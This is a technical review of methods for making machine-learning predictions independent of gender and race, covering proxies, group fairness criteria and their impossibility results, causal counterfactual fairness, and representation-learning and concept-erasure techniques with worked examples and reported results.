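# Making machine-learning predictions invariant to gender and race: methods, costs and evidence

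## What it means for a prediction not to depend on gender or race

A prediction is invariant to gender or race if it does not depend on that characteristic. Researchers define "does not depend" in several precise ways, some of which cannot hold at once when groups differ in their outcomes. Lenders use predictive models to screen loan applicants, police forces to deploy officers, and courts to inform decisions on bail and parole. Developers train these models on records of past decisions and outcomes, so the models tend to reproduce any discrimination in those records.

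For each person, the developer has an input X (a résumé, a credit history, a chest scan), a protected attribute A such as gender or race, and a true label Y, such as whether the person repaid a loan. The developer trains a rule that turns X into a prediction Ŷ with as few errors as possible on the recorded cases. Most papers let A and Y take only two values each, which keeps the formulas short but leaves out much about gender and race. The rule often produces a score between 0 and 1, and the user picks a threshold above which a score counts as a positive prediction. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive.

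### Why deleting the column fails

A model that is not given A can still depend on it through proxies, which are other inputs that carry information about A. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give the usual definition of "fairness through unawareness", under which an algorithm is fair so long as it does not explicitly use A. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, dismiss this approach as ineffective because a model can usually predict A from other features. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, cite the well-known case of a résumé-screening system that Amazon trained on hiring records from a male-dominated workforce. The system learned to penalise terms and experiences more common among women, and Amazon dropped it.

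Researchers measure how much information about gender or race remains by training a second classifier to guess the attribute. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021), a simple model based on word frequencies still told men's résumés from women's with an AUROC of 0.75 after names, gender-indicating words and hobbies were removed. BigBird, a neural language model for long documents, reached 0.82.

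Text can leak gender through small differences in word choice. Leininger and colleagues had language models write German résumés from 30 anonymous job-seeker profiles, pairing each profile with 40 different names. They removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles, then tested whether a word-frequency classifier could recover the gender of the missing name. It did so with an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.75 for Qwen3-8B. The most consistent clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. The classifier did little or no better than chance at telling whether the name had been Turkish or German (0.50 to 0.54). The language models introduced the gender signal, so the figures don't measure how much a person's own writing reveals their gender.

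Weak proxies can also reveal more in combination. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to nameless synthetic résumés for jobs in Singapore, then asked language models to guess the applicant's gender and ethnicity. With only languages listed, Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 score of 0.47 on gender, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Adding activities raised the score to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98. Languages alone were enough to guess ethnicity. The researchers chose their markers from common stereotypes, so gender and ethnicity would probably be harder to guess from real résumés.

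Deleting proxies doesn't solve the problem either, because many of them carry legitimate information. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives location as a standard example of a proxy, but location also determines whether someone can commute. A college name can signal race, and *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) uses it this way by adding one line about an alumni network at a historically Black or predominantly white institution. The paper acknowledges that the same line may also signal prestige, region and academic focus.

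Deleting the column can even create a dependence that was not there before. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that predicts accidents from car colour. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. Treat the preference for red as a number X, and let U stand for aggression, which the insurer cannot observe. In the simplest linear version,

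X = αA + βU and Y = γU, so Y = (γ/β)(X − αA).

A regression on car colour alone overcharges the racial group that prefers red cars, because it cannot subtract the effect of race on colour. Including race in the regression makes that subtraction possible (X − αA), so the premium depends only on aggression.

### How an incidental correlation enters the data

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways an attribute and a label can become associated when neither causes the other. One is confounding, where both have a common cause. Suppose people who review books are more cheerful than people who review clothes, and book buyers are also more likely to vote a review "helpful". A cheerful tone will then predict helpful votes because the type of product influences both.

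The other is selection, where a case enters the data only if it meets a condition that depends on both the attribute and the label. In a collection limited to films with at least 100 reviews, genre will predict quality if most romantic comedies reach that number but only the best horror films do. Hiring records can have the same problem. If a firm demanded more of women than of men and kept performance data only on the people it hired, the women in its data would outperform the men even if male and female applicants were equally able.

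Labels can be biased as well. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, point out that models of reoffending are meant to predict crime but learn from arrests, which probably over-represent minorities whom the police watch more closely, especially for drug offences. A label of 0 then means only that nobody caught the person reoffending. Selection adds to the problem, because a court learns whether someone reoffends only if it releases that person.

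A model can also treat a group badly without any such correlation. Chouldechova and Roth give the example of a majority whose students hire tutors and retake the SAT, an American college admission test, until they get a good score, while minority students do neither. The same score then means different things in the two groups. A single rule that minimises total error will fit the majority better because it is larger.

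Veitch and colleagues say explicitly that the analyst must judge whether a correlation is spurious, and that the answer depends on the application. It cannot be determined from the data. Sex strongly predicts breast cancer, so a doctor should take it into account, but it should not be used in a model that ranks accountants.

### Three ways to compare groups

The most widely used definitions of fairness compare statistics across groups. *Demographic parity* requires equal rates of positive predictions:

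Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

*Equalized odds*, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires the prediction Ŷ to be independent of the protected attribute A among people with the same true label. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means that groups have equal true positive rates (the share of qualified people whom the model accepts) and equal false positive rates (the share of unqualified people whom it accepts). *Calibration by group* requires scores to match the actual rate of positive labels within each group, so three quarters of the people in each group who score 0.75 should have a positive label.

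Suppose 600 of the 1,000 applicants in Group 1 qualify, and 300 of the 1,000 in Group 2. The table shows four possible predictors for these applicants.

| Predictor | Group | Accepted | True positive rate | False positive rate | Qualified among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 600 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| | 2 | 300 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Equal acceptance rates | 1 | 450 | 75% | 0% | 100% |
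| | 2 | 450 | 100% | 21% | 67% |
| Equal error rates | 1 | 560 | 80% | 20% | 86% |
| | 2 | 380 | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Calibrated score | 1 | 700 | 88% | 44% | 75% |
| | 2 | 100 | 25% | 4% | 75% |

The perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds and calibration, but it accepts 60% of one group and 30% of the other, so it misses demographic parity by 30 percentage points. Equalizing the acceptance rates means rejecting qualified people in Group 1, accepting unqualified people in Group 2, or both. Any common rate between 30% and 60% produces at least 300 errors among the 2,000 applicants. Hardt and colleagues count this against demographic parity, and add that a firm could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the acceptance rates matched. But demographic parity doesn't use Y, which is an advantage where the labels record past discrimination. Kusner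 and colleagues observe that equalizing true positive rates does not correct a label that reflects unequal policing.

The last predictor in the table gives only two scores, 0.75 and 0.25, and both are accurate in both groups. Yet a qualified applicant has an 88% chance of getting the higher score in Group 1 and a 25% chance in Group 2.

No cleverer design would remove these conflicts. Write p for a group's base rate, t for the true positive rate and f for the false positive rate. The share of the group that the model accepts is

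tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p.

If t and f are the same in both groups but p differs, the shares can match only when t = f. The model then accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often, which makes it useless. Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration when base rates differ, because the average of a calibrated score within each group equals that group's base rate, so the average scores differ too.

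The conflict between calibration and equal error rates is the subject of a theorem by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Let a be the average score of people with a positive label and b the average score of people with a negative one, and suppose both averages are the same in the two groups. Calibration then requires

p = pa + (1 − p)b

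in each group. This equation is linear in p, and two different base rates can both satisfy it only if a = 1 and b = 0, which is perfect prediction. So the conditions hold together only when base rates are equal or the predictor makes no mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that satisfying the conditions approximately requires coming close to one of those two cases, and that it makes no difference whether a computer or a judge assigns the scores.

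The theorem explains a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants by their risk of reoffending. Critics showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Others replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both can be true. Because the groups had different rearrest rates and the predictions were imperfect, equally calibrated scores were bound to produce some disparity of this kind.

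### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

Group criteria provide guarantees only for "average" members of a group, as Chouldechova and Roth describe them, and not for any particular person. Group criteria also don't take into account how a disparity arose. Hardt and colleagues proved that two situations can have identical statistics for the protected attribute A, the outcome Y and the prediction Ŷ, even though they have different causal structures and perhaps differ in how fair they seem intuitively.

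A causal model includes a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the insurance example, arrows run from race to car colour and from aggression to both car colour and accidents. For each effect, the model also has an equation that determines its value from its causes, including unmeasured background factors. An *intervention* fixes a variable from outside the model and leaves the other equations unchanged. Observing that someone drives a red car is evidence that they are aggressive, but intervening to repaint the car does not change how aggressive they are.

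A *counterfactual* applies an intervention to one individual whose circumstances are already partly known. Kusner and colleagues set out the standard three-step procedure. The analyst first infers how aggressive the driver is likely to be from the driver's actual race and car colour, then sets race to a different value, and finally recomputes everything downstream of race. The colour of the car may change, but the inferred aggression stays fixed. If the premium does not change, the prediction for this driver is *counterfactually fair*. The accuracy of this result depends on the graph and the equations, and Kusner and colleagues call specifying those equations a strong assumption.

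The direction of the arrows between X and Y matters too. Veitch and colleagues showed that this direction, together with the source of the incidental correlation, determines which statistical pattern a counterfactually invariant predictor must display. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) pointed out that learning problems do not always predict effects from causes, and *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that many classifiers turned out to predict causes from effects. In the *causal direction* the features cause the label, as when the text of a product review leads readers to vote it helpful, while in the *anti-causal direction* the label causes the features, as when a critic's opinion of a film shapes the words of the review or a disease produces the shadow on a scan. A résumé is a cause of the employer's decision to interview but an effect of the applicant's skill, so predicting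 interview decisions and predicting measured skill are different causal problems even when the inputs are identical.

Many methods remove the attribute from a representation Z, the list of numbers a model computes from X before it predicts, with a penalty during training or an edit afterwards. *Marginal invariance* means that Z or Ŷ has the same distribution in every group (Z ⊥ A). For a yes-or-no prediction, this is demographic parity. *Class-conditional invariance* means that the distribution is the same across groups among people with the same true label (Z ⊥ A | Y). For the prediction Ŷ, this is equalized odds. *Counterfactual invariance* means that a person's prediction would have been the same if their attribute had been different, with everything the attribute does not cause held fixed.

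## How training penalties and edits remove an attribute

Most of these methods change ordinary training by adding one term to the quantity it minimises:

task loss + λ × invariance penalty.

Training minimizes the task loss, which measures prediction errors, plus λ times an invariance penalty, which grows as the representation Z or the prediction Ŷ depends more on the attribute A. The developer chooses λ, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) describes most work in the field this way, but gives the task loss weight 1 − γ and the penalty weight γ, so γ = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1, and γ = 0.95 to λ = 19.

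A larger λ usually reduces dependence on the attribute and increases prediction errors, but it does not improve every measure of fairness. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, trained models to predict which people in a Dutch census had high-level occupations. They first removed half of the positive cases among women, which left base rates of 20% for women and 62% for men. Strengthening a penalty on marginal dependence narrowed the gap between the sexes in positive predictions but also lowered the AUROC. The gap in error rates stayed near 0.05, its level under ordinary training, while the penalty was weak, but reached 0.31 at the strongest setting.

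Developers often penalise Z instead of Ŷ because other people can then build their own predictors on it. Cerrato and colleagues imagine a trusted regulator who has access to A, computes Z, and passes only Z to the organisation making the decisions. The fairness of Z carries over to any prediction Ŷ = h(Z), provided that neither h nor the threshold uses A. The two proofs take a line each:

- If Z ⊥ A, then Pr(h(Z) = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(h(Z) = 1 | A = 1), which is demographic parity.
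- If Z ⊥ A | Y, then Pr(h(Z) = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(h(Z) = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for each y, which is equalized odds.

The converses are false. For example, a predictor can accept 40% of each group at one threshold even if the groups' scores are distributed differently above and below it.

### Prototypes and maximum mean discrepancy

Zemel and colleagues started this line of work in 2013 with a method based on prototypes, a small set of reference points in the input space. The method gives each person a probability of belonging to each prototype, which is higher for nearer prototypes. Training moves the prototypes to reduce a weighted sum of three losses: the error in predicting Y, the error in reconstructing X, and the difference between the groups' average probabilities. For example, if there are two prototypes and women average 0.7 on the first while men average 0.5, their averages on the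 second are 0.3 and 0.5, and the group loss is |0.7 − 0.5| + |0.3 − 0.5| = 0.4.

A group loss of zero makes Z independent of A if the system picks one prototype at random with these probabilities and passes on only the prototype's number. If it passes on the probabilities themselves, the groups have the same average probabilities but may differ in every other way.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect those other differences. Choose a list of features ψ(z), for example z and z², and average each feature within each group. MMD² is the squared distance between the two lists of averages:

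MMD² = ‖mean of ψ(z) in group 0 − mean of ψ(z) in group 1‖².

Expanding the square leaves only products of the form k(z, z′) = ψ(z)·ψ(z′). This function k is the *kernel*, and choosing it directly saves writing out the features:

MMD² = (average k within group 0) + (average k within group 1) − 2 × (average k between the groups).

A linear kernel, k(z, z′) = z·z′, compares only the groups' means. A Gaussian kernel, k(z, z′) = exp(−c‖z − z′‖²), corresponds to an infinite list of features. With unlimited data, its MMD is zero only if the two groups' distributions are identical.

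Suppose three people in one group have scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and three in another have 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Both means are 0.5, so the linear kernel gives an MMD of zero, but a cut-off of 0.7 selects one person from the first group and nobody from the second. A Gaussian kernel with c = 10 gives an MMD² of about 0.38. With c = 0.1 it gives about 0.0002, because such a wide kernel treats all six scores as nearly the same. A penalty with a badly chosen c can be close to zero even when the groups differ.

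*The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) added an MMD penalty to a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses X into a noisy Z and then reconstructs X from it. The reconstruction step also received A, so Z did not have to contain it. This removes part of the dependence between Z and A, but if Y is correlated with A, information about A can still enter Z along with information about Y. The MMD penalty penalizes the dependence that remains.

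The full formula is slow because it compares every pair of people in a training batch, so Louizos and colleagues approximated it with 500 random cosine features. For more than two groups, they compared the distribution of Z in each group with its distribution in the whole population. Their tests provide little evidence about gender or race, because two of their three fairness datasets used age as the attribute, and the third, which used gender, had only 1,000 records.

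### Adversaries and mutual information

A developer can also measure dependence by training a second network, the *adversary*, to predict A from Z. Edwards and Storkey used this approach in 2016, and Madras and colleagues developed it in 2018. The objective becomes

task loss − λ × adversary's loss.

Training adjusts the adversary to lower its own loss, and adjusts the encoder (the network that computes Z) to raise the adversary's loss while keeping the task loss low. Ganin and colleagues did both in the same update by placing a *gradient reversal* layer between Z and the adversary. This layer leaves values unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass, so the update makes the adversary better at predicting A and makes Z less useful for predicting it.

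*Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) attached an adversary directly to the encoder of a variational autoencoder. It argues that the earlier MMD penalty does not extend easily to attributes that are continuous or have more than two values. Louizos and colleagues had already given a version for several groups, so the objection applies mainly to continuous attributes, such as age in years.

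*SensitiveNets* (Morales, Fierrez and colleagues, 2019) applied an adversarial penalty to face recognition. It took the list of numbers that an already trained network computes from a photograph, and trained extra layers to keep photographs of the same person close together while removing gender and ethnicity. The penalty was log(1 + |0.9 − P|), where P is the probability that a detector assigns to one fixed class, such as "male". It is smallest when the detector gives 0.9 for every face.

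A gender or ethnicity detector can stop working even though the information remains in another form. Morales and colleagues therefore retrained their detectors after adding each layer, and found that they needed at least three layers. The photographs with gender and ethnicity labels could be different from those used to train the network to recognise people, which helps because such labels are scarce.

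Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, identify two weaknesses of adversarial training. The optimisation often fails to reach the best solution, and the training protects only against the kind of adversary the developer chose, so a different kind may still recover A. They demonstrate the first weakness on a problem with a known solution. One group's points cluster around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), the other's around (−3, −3) and (3, −3), and the label is 1 when a point's two coordinates have the same sign. Reversing both signs for the second group makes the groups' distributions identical, and the sign of the first coordinate then gives the label almost perfectly. In 100 runs from different random starts, adversarial training rarely found a representation that hid the group.

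Information theory gives a measure of dependence that does not rely on any particular adversary. The mutual information I(Z; A) is zero exactly when Z and A are independent. With two equally common groups, it reaches one bit when Z reveals the group completely. It can be written as

I(Z; A) = H(A) − H(A | Z),

where H(A) is the uncertainty about a person's group and H(A | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. An adversary's average log loss is never below H(A | Z). Subtracting that loss from H(A) therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and a weak adversary makes the information look smaller than it is. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, describe two methods, ICVAE and LMIFR, that limit an upper bound on mutual information instead.

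Cerrato and colleagues proved that if each layer of a network is deterministic and one-to-one, so that different inputs always give different outputs, then I(Z; A) = I(X; A) at every layer. This seems to rule out many of these methods, because someone who knew the network could recover X from Z and infer as much about A as before. Training can make the attribute harder to extract in practice, but the information is still present.

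The theorem has exceptions. Adding noise breaks the one-to-one relation. Rounding to a few bits or using the common ReLU activation, which turns negative values into zero, can break it too. Cerrato and colleagues also apply the theorem to layers with fewer outputs than inputs, which requires an extra assumption because such a layer can give the same output for two different inputs.

### Bounds that hold for every predictor

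Balunović and colleagues avoid the problem by using two encoders, one for each group. Both are *normalizing flows*, which are invertible networks designed to make probability densities easy to calculate. If f_a is the encoder for group a and p_a is the density of that group's inputs, the density of its representations is

p_a(f_a⁻¹(z)) × |det ∂f_a⁻¹/∂z|.

The second factor corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes space around z. Training makes the two groups' densities more similar. Each encoder is one-to-one, but the same z can come from one input in group 0 and a different input in group 1, so Z need not reveal the group.

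Known densities also give the best possible adversary, which simply guesses the group with the higher density at z. Let Δ be the largest gap between the groups in positive predictions that any yes-or-no predictor can produce from Z. When the groups count equally, no adversary can guess A with accuracy above

(1 + Δ)/2.

If Δ = 0.1, for instance, nobody can guess the group correctly more than 55% of the time, and no predictor can deviate from demographic parity by more than 10 percentage points.

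The bound is exact only if the developer knows how each group's inputs are distributed. In practice the developer estimates those distributions from data, so the bound is only as accurate as the estimates. When Parikh and colleagues used the method on the Dutch census, the bound on adversary accuracy was 51%, and an adversary they trained reached 50%. The method also needs each person's A to choose the right encoder, which may be difficult where an organisation does not collect A or is not allowed to use it.

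Luo and colleagues replaced density estimates with a statistical test. The user of their method, FRG, sets a limit ε on the demographic parity gap and an acceptable failure probability δ. FRG then works in four steps:

1. It divides the training data into a large part and a small part.
2. It uses the large part to train a representation that will probably respect the limit, and then an adversary that predicts A from it.
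3. It measures the adversary's demographic parity gap on the small part and calculates an upper confidence bound.
4. It returns the representation if the bound is at most ε, and otherwise reports "No Solution Found".

The adversary represents the worst predictor anyone might build. Luo and colleagues proved that the demographic parity gap equals |Cov(Ŷ, A)| / Var(A) when Ŷ and A each take two values, so the predictor with the largest absolute covariance with A also has the largest gap. FRG tests only one candidate, because testing many until one passed would invalidate the confidence level.

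FRG guarantees that the probability of returning a representation that breaks the limit is at most δ. The proof assumes independent samples from one population, enough data for a t-test, and an optimal adversary. The last assumption is the hardest to check because, in practice, FRG trains an ordinary network as the adversary and treats it as close to optimal.

In experiments on income and health data with δ = 0.1, FRG returned a solution in at least 90% of runs and stayed within the limit in at least 90%. Most of the six older methods that Luo and colleagues tested exceeded the limit more often, even after passing on validation data. An earlier certified method, FARE, stayed within the limits, but the bounds it certified were often several times larger than the ε the user wanted. Each experiment had only 20 runs, too few to distinguish a failure rate of 10% from one somewhat higher.

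### Matching groups within each label

The methods described so far mostly aim at marginal invariance. For class-conditional invariance, the developer compares groups only among people with the same true label. With MMD, the penalty becomes the sum over y of the MMD² between Z in group 0 and Z in group 1 among people with Y = y. With an adversary, the developer gives it Y as well as Z, so it can no longer reduce its loss by using Z to work out Y and then guessing A from Y. Veitch and colleagues showed that the causal structure of the problem can determine which version is appropriate.

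The class-conditional version needs true labels during training and enough examples of every combination of group and label. Parikh and colleagues tested the class-conditional flow on five tabular datasets. It reduced the equalized odds gap on four of them but increased it from 0.20 to 0.28 on the fifth, a small dataset of crime rates in American communities, where one group had fewer than 80 test cases for some labels.

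The two versions also behave differently when base rates change. If p is a group's base rate, its representations have the distribution

p × (distribution when Y = 1) + (1 − p) × (distribution when Y = 0).

Class-conditional invariance makes each of the two distributions in brackets the same across groups, and a change in p does not affect them. Marginal invariance makes the whole mixture the same across groups, so it generally no longer holds when p changes in only one group. Both claims assume that the distribution of inputs for people with a given label and attribute does not change.

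A penalty on means takes much less computation than one on whole distributions, but the example of the six scores suggests it may achieve little. Parikh and colleagues tested this on the Dutch census by constraining the model's score directly. A gap of zero in the table means the groups are equal.

| Constraint on the score | AUROC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
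| None (ordinary training) | 0.896 | 0.296 | 0.055 |
| Same mean within each label (λ = 100) | 0.883 | 0.266 | 0.081 |
| Same distribution within each label | 0.881 | 0.257 | 0.024 |
| Same distribution overall | 0.813 | 0.006 | 0.258 |

The penalty on means reduced the differences between men's and women's average scores within each label to zero. Yet the equalized odds gap grew slightly, because the shapes of the score distributions still differed and error rates depend on how many people score above or below a threshold. The difference in average error between the sexes also rose from 0.22 to 0.41. Matching the whole distribution within each label had almost the same AUROC and more than halved the equalized odds gap.

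### Linear concept erasure

Concept erasure usually edits a representation that already exists, including the internal representations of language models. The developer finds the directions in Z that carry information about A and removes them. *Iterative nullspace projection*, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, repeats a simple procedure. The developer trains a linear classifier to predict A, which gives a direction w, and subtracts from every z its component along w:

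z − w(w·z)/‖w‖².

The developer then trains a new classifier on the result and removes its direction too, repeating until a linear classifier predicts the attribute no better than chance. Each round removes another dimension, along with any other information in it.

In 2023 Belrose and colleagues introduced LEACE, which replaces the repetition with a single formula. It relies on the fact that linear erasure is perfect exactly when every group has the same mean of Z. When the means are equal, no linear predictor of A has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss such as squared error or log loss.

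Replacing each person's output from a linear predictor b + w·Z with the average output of that person's group cannot increase the expected loss, because the loss is convex. If Z has the same mean μ in both groups, that average is b + w·μ for everyone, which is a constant guess. So no linear predictor can have a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.

With two groups, let d be the difference between their means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of Z. LEACE replaces z with

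z − d × [d·Σ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [d·Σ⁻¹d].

LEACE makes the two groups' mean representations equal, and it changes the representation less on average than any other linear edit that does so. It removes one dimension, whereas iterative projection may remove many.

"Perfect" has a narrow meaning here. The six scores in the earlier example already have equal group means, so LEACE would leave them unchanged. Yet a rule that assigns scores above 0.7 to the first group and the rest to the second is right for four of the six people, while a constant guess is right for three. A rule that also assigns very low scores to the first group is right for five. The theorem still holds because it covers only convex losses, and the share of wrong guesses is not one. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) overstates the result when it summarises LEACE as making every linear function of Z independent of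 A. The score itself is a linear function of Z, and its distribution differs between the groups.

### KINDER and several attributes at once

Mogharabin and colleagues designed KINDER to go beyond linear erasure and to handle several attributes together. It has three steps:

1. It converts Z into a longer list of random cosine features, whose products approximate a Gaussian kernel.
2. It keeps a running average of these features for each group, called the group's prototype, and finds the directions along which the prototypes differ.
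3. It projects the features onto the space at right angles to those directions, and passes the result to the predictor.

In its simplest form, KINDER removes at most one fewer direction than there are groups. A developer can treat each combination of attributes as a group, so two sexes and four racial categories would make eight groups, and KINDER would remove at most seven directions. More elaborate versions also compare the groups' covariances and higher moments. A label-aware version keeps a separate prototype for each combination of group and label, to reduce the risk of removing information needed for the task. KINDER requires group labels to find the directions, but it can then process data about new people without knowing their attributes.

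Mogharabin and colleagues proved that KINDER makes representations fully independent of group in an idealised case, where every group's representation is a shifted and linearly transformed copy of the same underlying variable. Removing the directions in which the copies differ then leaves nothing that depends on the group. Without that assumption, they proved only that the chosen prototypes are equal after projection. Full independence follows if the prototypes determine the whole distribution, which a developer can't easily confirm.

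The Gaussian kernel does not close this gap by itself. A simplified version with only two features, z and z², shows this. For the six scores, the groups have the same average z but different averages of z² (0.34 and 0.26). Removing the direction of difference deletes z² and leaves z unchanged, so the cut-off of 0.7 still selects a third of one group and none of the other. Comparing variances as well would reveal the difference in z, but removing that direction too would leave no features for prediction.

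KINDER's results are good, though part of the advantage comes from retraining the predictor. Mogharabin and colleagues trained the network with KINDER built in, using MIMIC-IV hospital records, and considered gender, race and age together. Accuracy was 92.0% with KINDER and 91.9% without it. A combined measure of group differences fell from 23.2 to 15.4 for race and from 2.1 to 0.7 for gender, but rose from 2.5 to 3.3 for age. Accuracy in the worst-off combination of groups rose from 65.8% to 68.7%.

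They then replaced the trained predictor with a simple linear one, as they had for the older erasure methods. KINDER's accuracy fell to 80.6%, close to LEACE's 78.3%, and its race gap was 22.5, slightly larger than LEACE's 21.4. An edit made after training can leave the original predictor poorly matched to the new representation, so training the two together may matter as much as the choice of directions.

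KINDER did better as an edit applied after training, where the task was to predict people's occupations from short biographies. In the occupation with the largest disparity, it reduced the gap in true positive rates from 47.3 to 41.5 percentage points, while LEACE reduced it to 45.2. Overall accuracy with KINDER rose by one point. It was less successful when the task was to predict a numerical outcome from the hospital records. The average error of one network fell from 2.59 to 2.52, but the error for the worst-off combination of groups rose from 5.55 to 7.01.

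## Counterfactual invariance and what ordinary data can show about it

Penalties such as MMD compare one group of people with another. Counterfactual fairness compares each person with the same person under a different attribute. Kusner and colleagues call a prediction counterfactually fair if, for every input x, attribute a, alternative a′ and outcome y,

Pr(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

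Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the person would have received if an intervention had set A to a′. Both sides condition on the person's actual input and attribute, so they refer to the same person. The definition uses probabilities because x and a may not fully determine the person's background factors U.

Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f counterfactually invariant if

f(X(a)) = f(X(a′))

for all a and a′, with probability 1. X(a) is the input the person would have had with attribute a, with everything else held fixed. This condition looks stricter because it compares values instead of probabilities, but Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, proved that the two are equivalent for any predictor that is a fixed function of X. Knowing that X = x settles the actual prediction, which is f(x). The left side of the first equation therefore puts all its probability on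 f(x). The right side must do so too, so the counterfactual prediction can't differ.

A distributional condition is weaker. It requires only that

Pr(f(X(a)) = y) = Pr(f(X(a′)) = y),

which means that the predictions would have the same distribution if everyone had attribute a as if everyone had a′. Kusner and colleagues object that this would allow a model to discriminate strongly against half the population and strongly in favour of the other half.

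Suppose an employer's test has two versions. Men pass the first and fail the second, while women do the reverse, and a fair coin decides which version each applicant takes. Let A = 1 for men and U = 1 for the second version. Then X = A xor U, which is 1 (a pass) when exactly one of A and U is 1. If the employer accepts everyone who passes, so that f(X) = X, it accepts half the men and half the women. Yet every applicant would have had the opposite result if their gender had been different and the version the same. If the label records who passed, the predictor makes no mistakes, so it also satisfies equalized odds and calibration.

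A predictor can also be counterfactually invariant and still select men and women at different rates. Suppose 60% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants are qualified, and the only input is a feature that qualified applicants have and others lack. The gap comes from where the employer advertised, so changing an applicant's gender would not change whether that applicant is qualified. If the predictor accepts everyone with the feature, changing an applicant's gender would never change its decision, but its selection rates would differ by 30 percentage points.

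This second verdict depends on what caused the gap. If gender had caused some women to be unqualified, for example because earlier employers refused to train them, then the feature would change with gender and the same predictor would not be invariant. Kusner and colleagues similarly argue that if prejudiced employers leave some people jobless and therefore more likely to default on loans, even a perfect prediction of default is not counterfactually fair.

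### What each causal graph implies

Nobody observes the same person with two different attributes, so Veitch and colleagues looked for consequences of invariance that ordinary data can reveal. They divide X into three parts:

- X₀, which A does not affect.
- A part that A affects but that has no causal link to Y.
- A shared part, which A affects and which also has a causal link to Y.

In product reviews, for example, A could be the reviewer's mood and Y whether readers vote the review helpful. The topic might belong to X₀. Cheerful adjectives that readers ignore belong to the second part. Length may belong to the shared part, because an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more useful review.

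A predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends on X only through X₀, the part of X that A does not affect. X₀ need not be a separate column in the data. Fawkes and Evans give an example in which X = 2A + U, where U is 0 or 1 with equal probability. X is 0 or 1 in one group and 2 or 3 in the other, so A affects X. But whether X is odd depends only on U, so a predictor that uses only whether X is odd is invariant.

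The causal graph determines whether X₀ can carry information about A. An association passes along a path of arrows through an intermediate step or a common cause, unless the analyst holds that variable fixed. A common effect blocks the path until the analyst holds it fixed. Genre came to predict quality in the collection of films with at least 100 reviews because the films were selected by their number of reviews, which is a common effect of genre and quality.

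In the causal direction, where X affects Y, two kinds of path can connect X₀ to A when there is confounding but no selection:

X₀ → Y ← shared part ← A

X₀ → Y ← common cause → A

Y is a common effect on both paths between A and X₀, so it blocks them. X₀ is therefore independent of A, and so is any function of X₀. An invariant predictor is such a function, so it must satisfy f(X) ⊥ A.

In the anti-causal direction, where Y affects X, the relevant paths are

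X₀ ← Y ← common cause → A

X₀ ← Y → selection ← A.

Both paths are open, the second because the data contain only selected cases, which amounts to holding the selection fixed. Y is not a common effect on either path, so holding Y fixed blocks both. An invariant predictor must therefore satisfy f(X) ⊥ A | Y, whether the association between A and Y comes from confounding, selection or both.

Selection in the causal direction is more complicated. It opens the path

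X₀ → Y → selection ← A,

and holding Y fixed closes it again. But holding Y fixed also opens the two paths on which Y is a common effect. The condition f(X) ⊥ A | Y therefore follows only if there is no confounding and the rest of X says nothing more about Y once X₀ and A are known. Veitch and colleagues call such an association between A and Y "purely spurious". If the data involve both confounding and selection, their theorem gives no condition for the causal direction.

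Each condition leads to a penalty on the predictions:

| How the data arose | An invariant f must satisfy | MMD penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Y affects X | f(X) ⊥ A given Y | Between the groups within each label, summed over labels |
| X affects Y, with confounding only | f(X) ⊥ A | Between the groups overall |
| X affects Y, with selection only and a purely spurious association | f(X) ⊥ A given Y | Between the groups within each label, summed over labels |

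Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the second row and equalized odds in the other two. A developer could therefore aim for counterfactual fairness and use the graph to choose the group criterion. Veitch and colleagues leave open whether that would be ethically sound.

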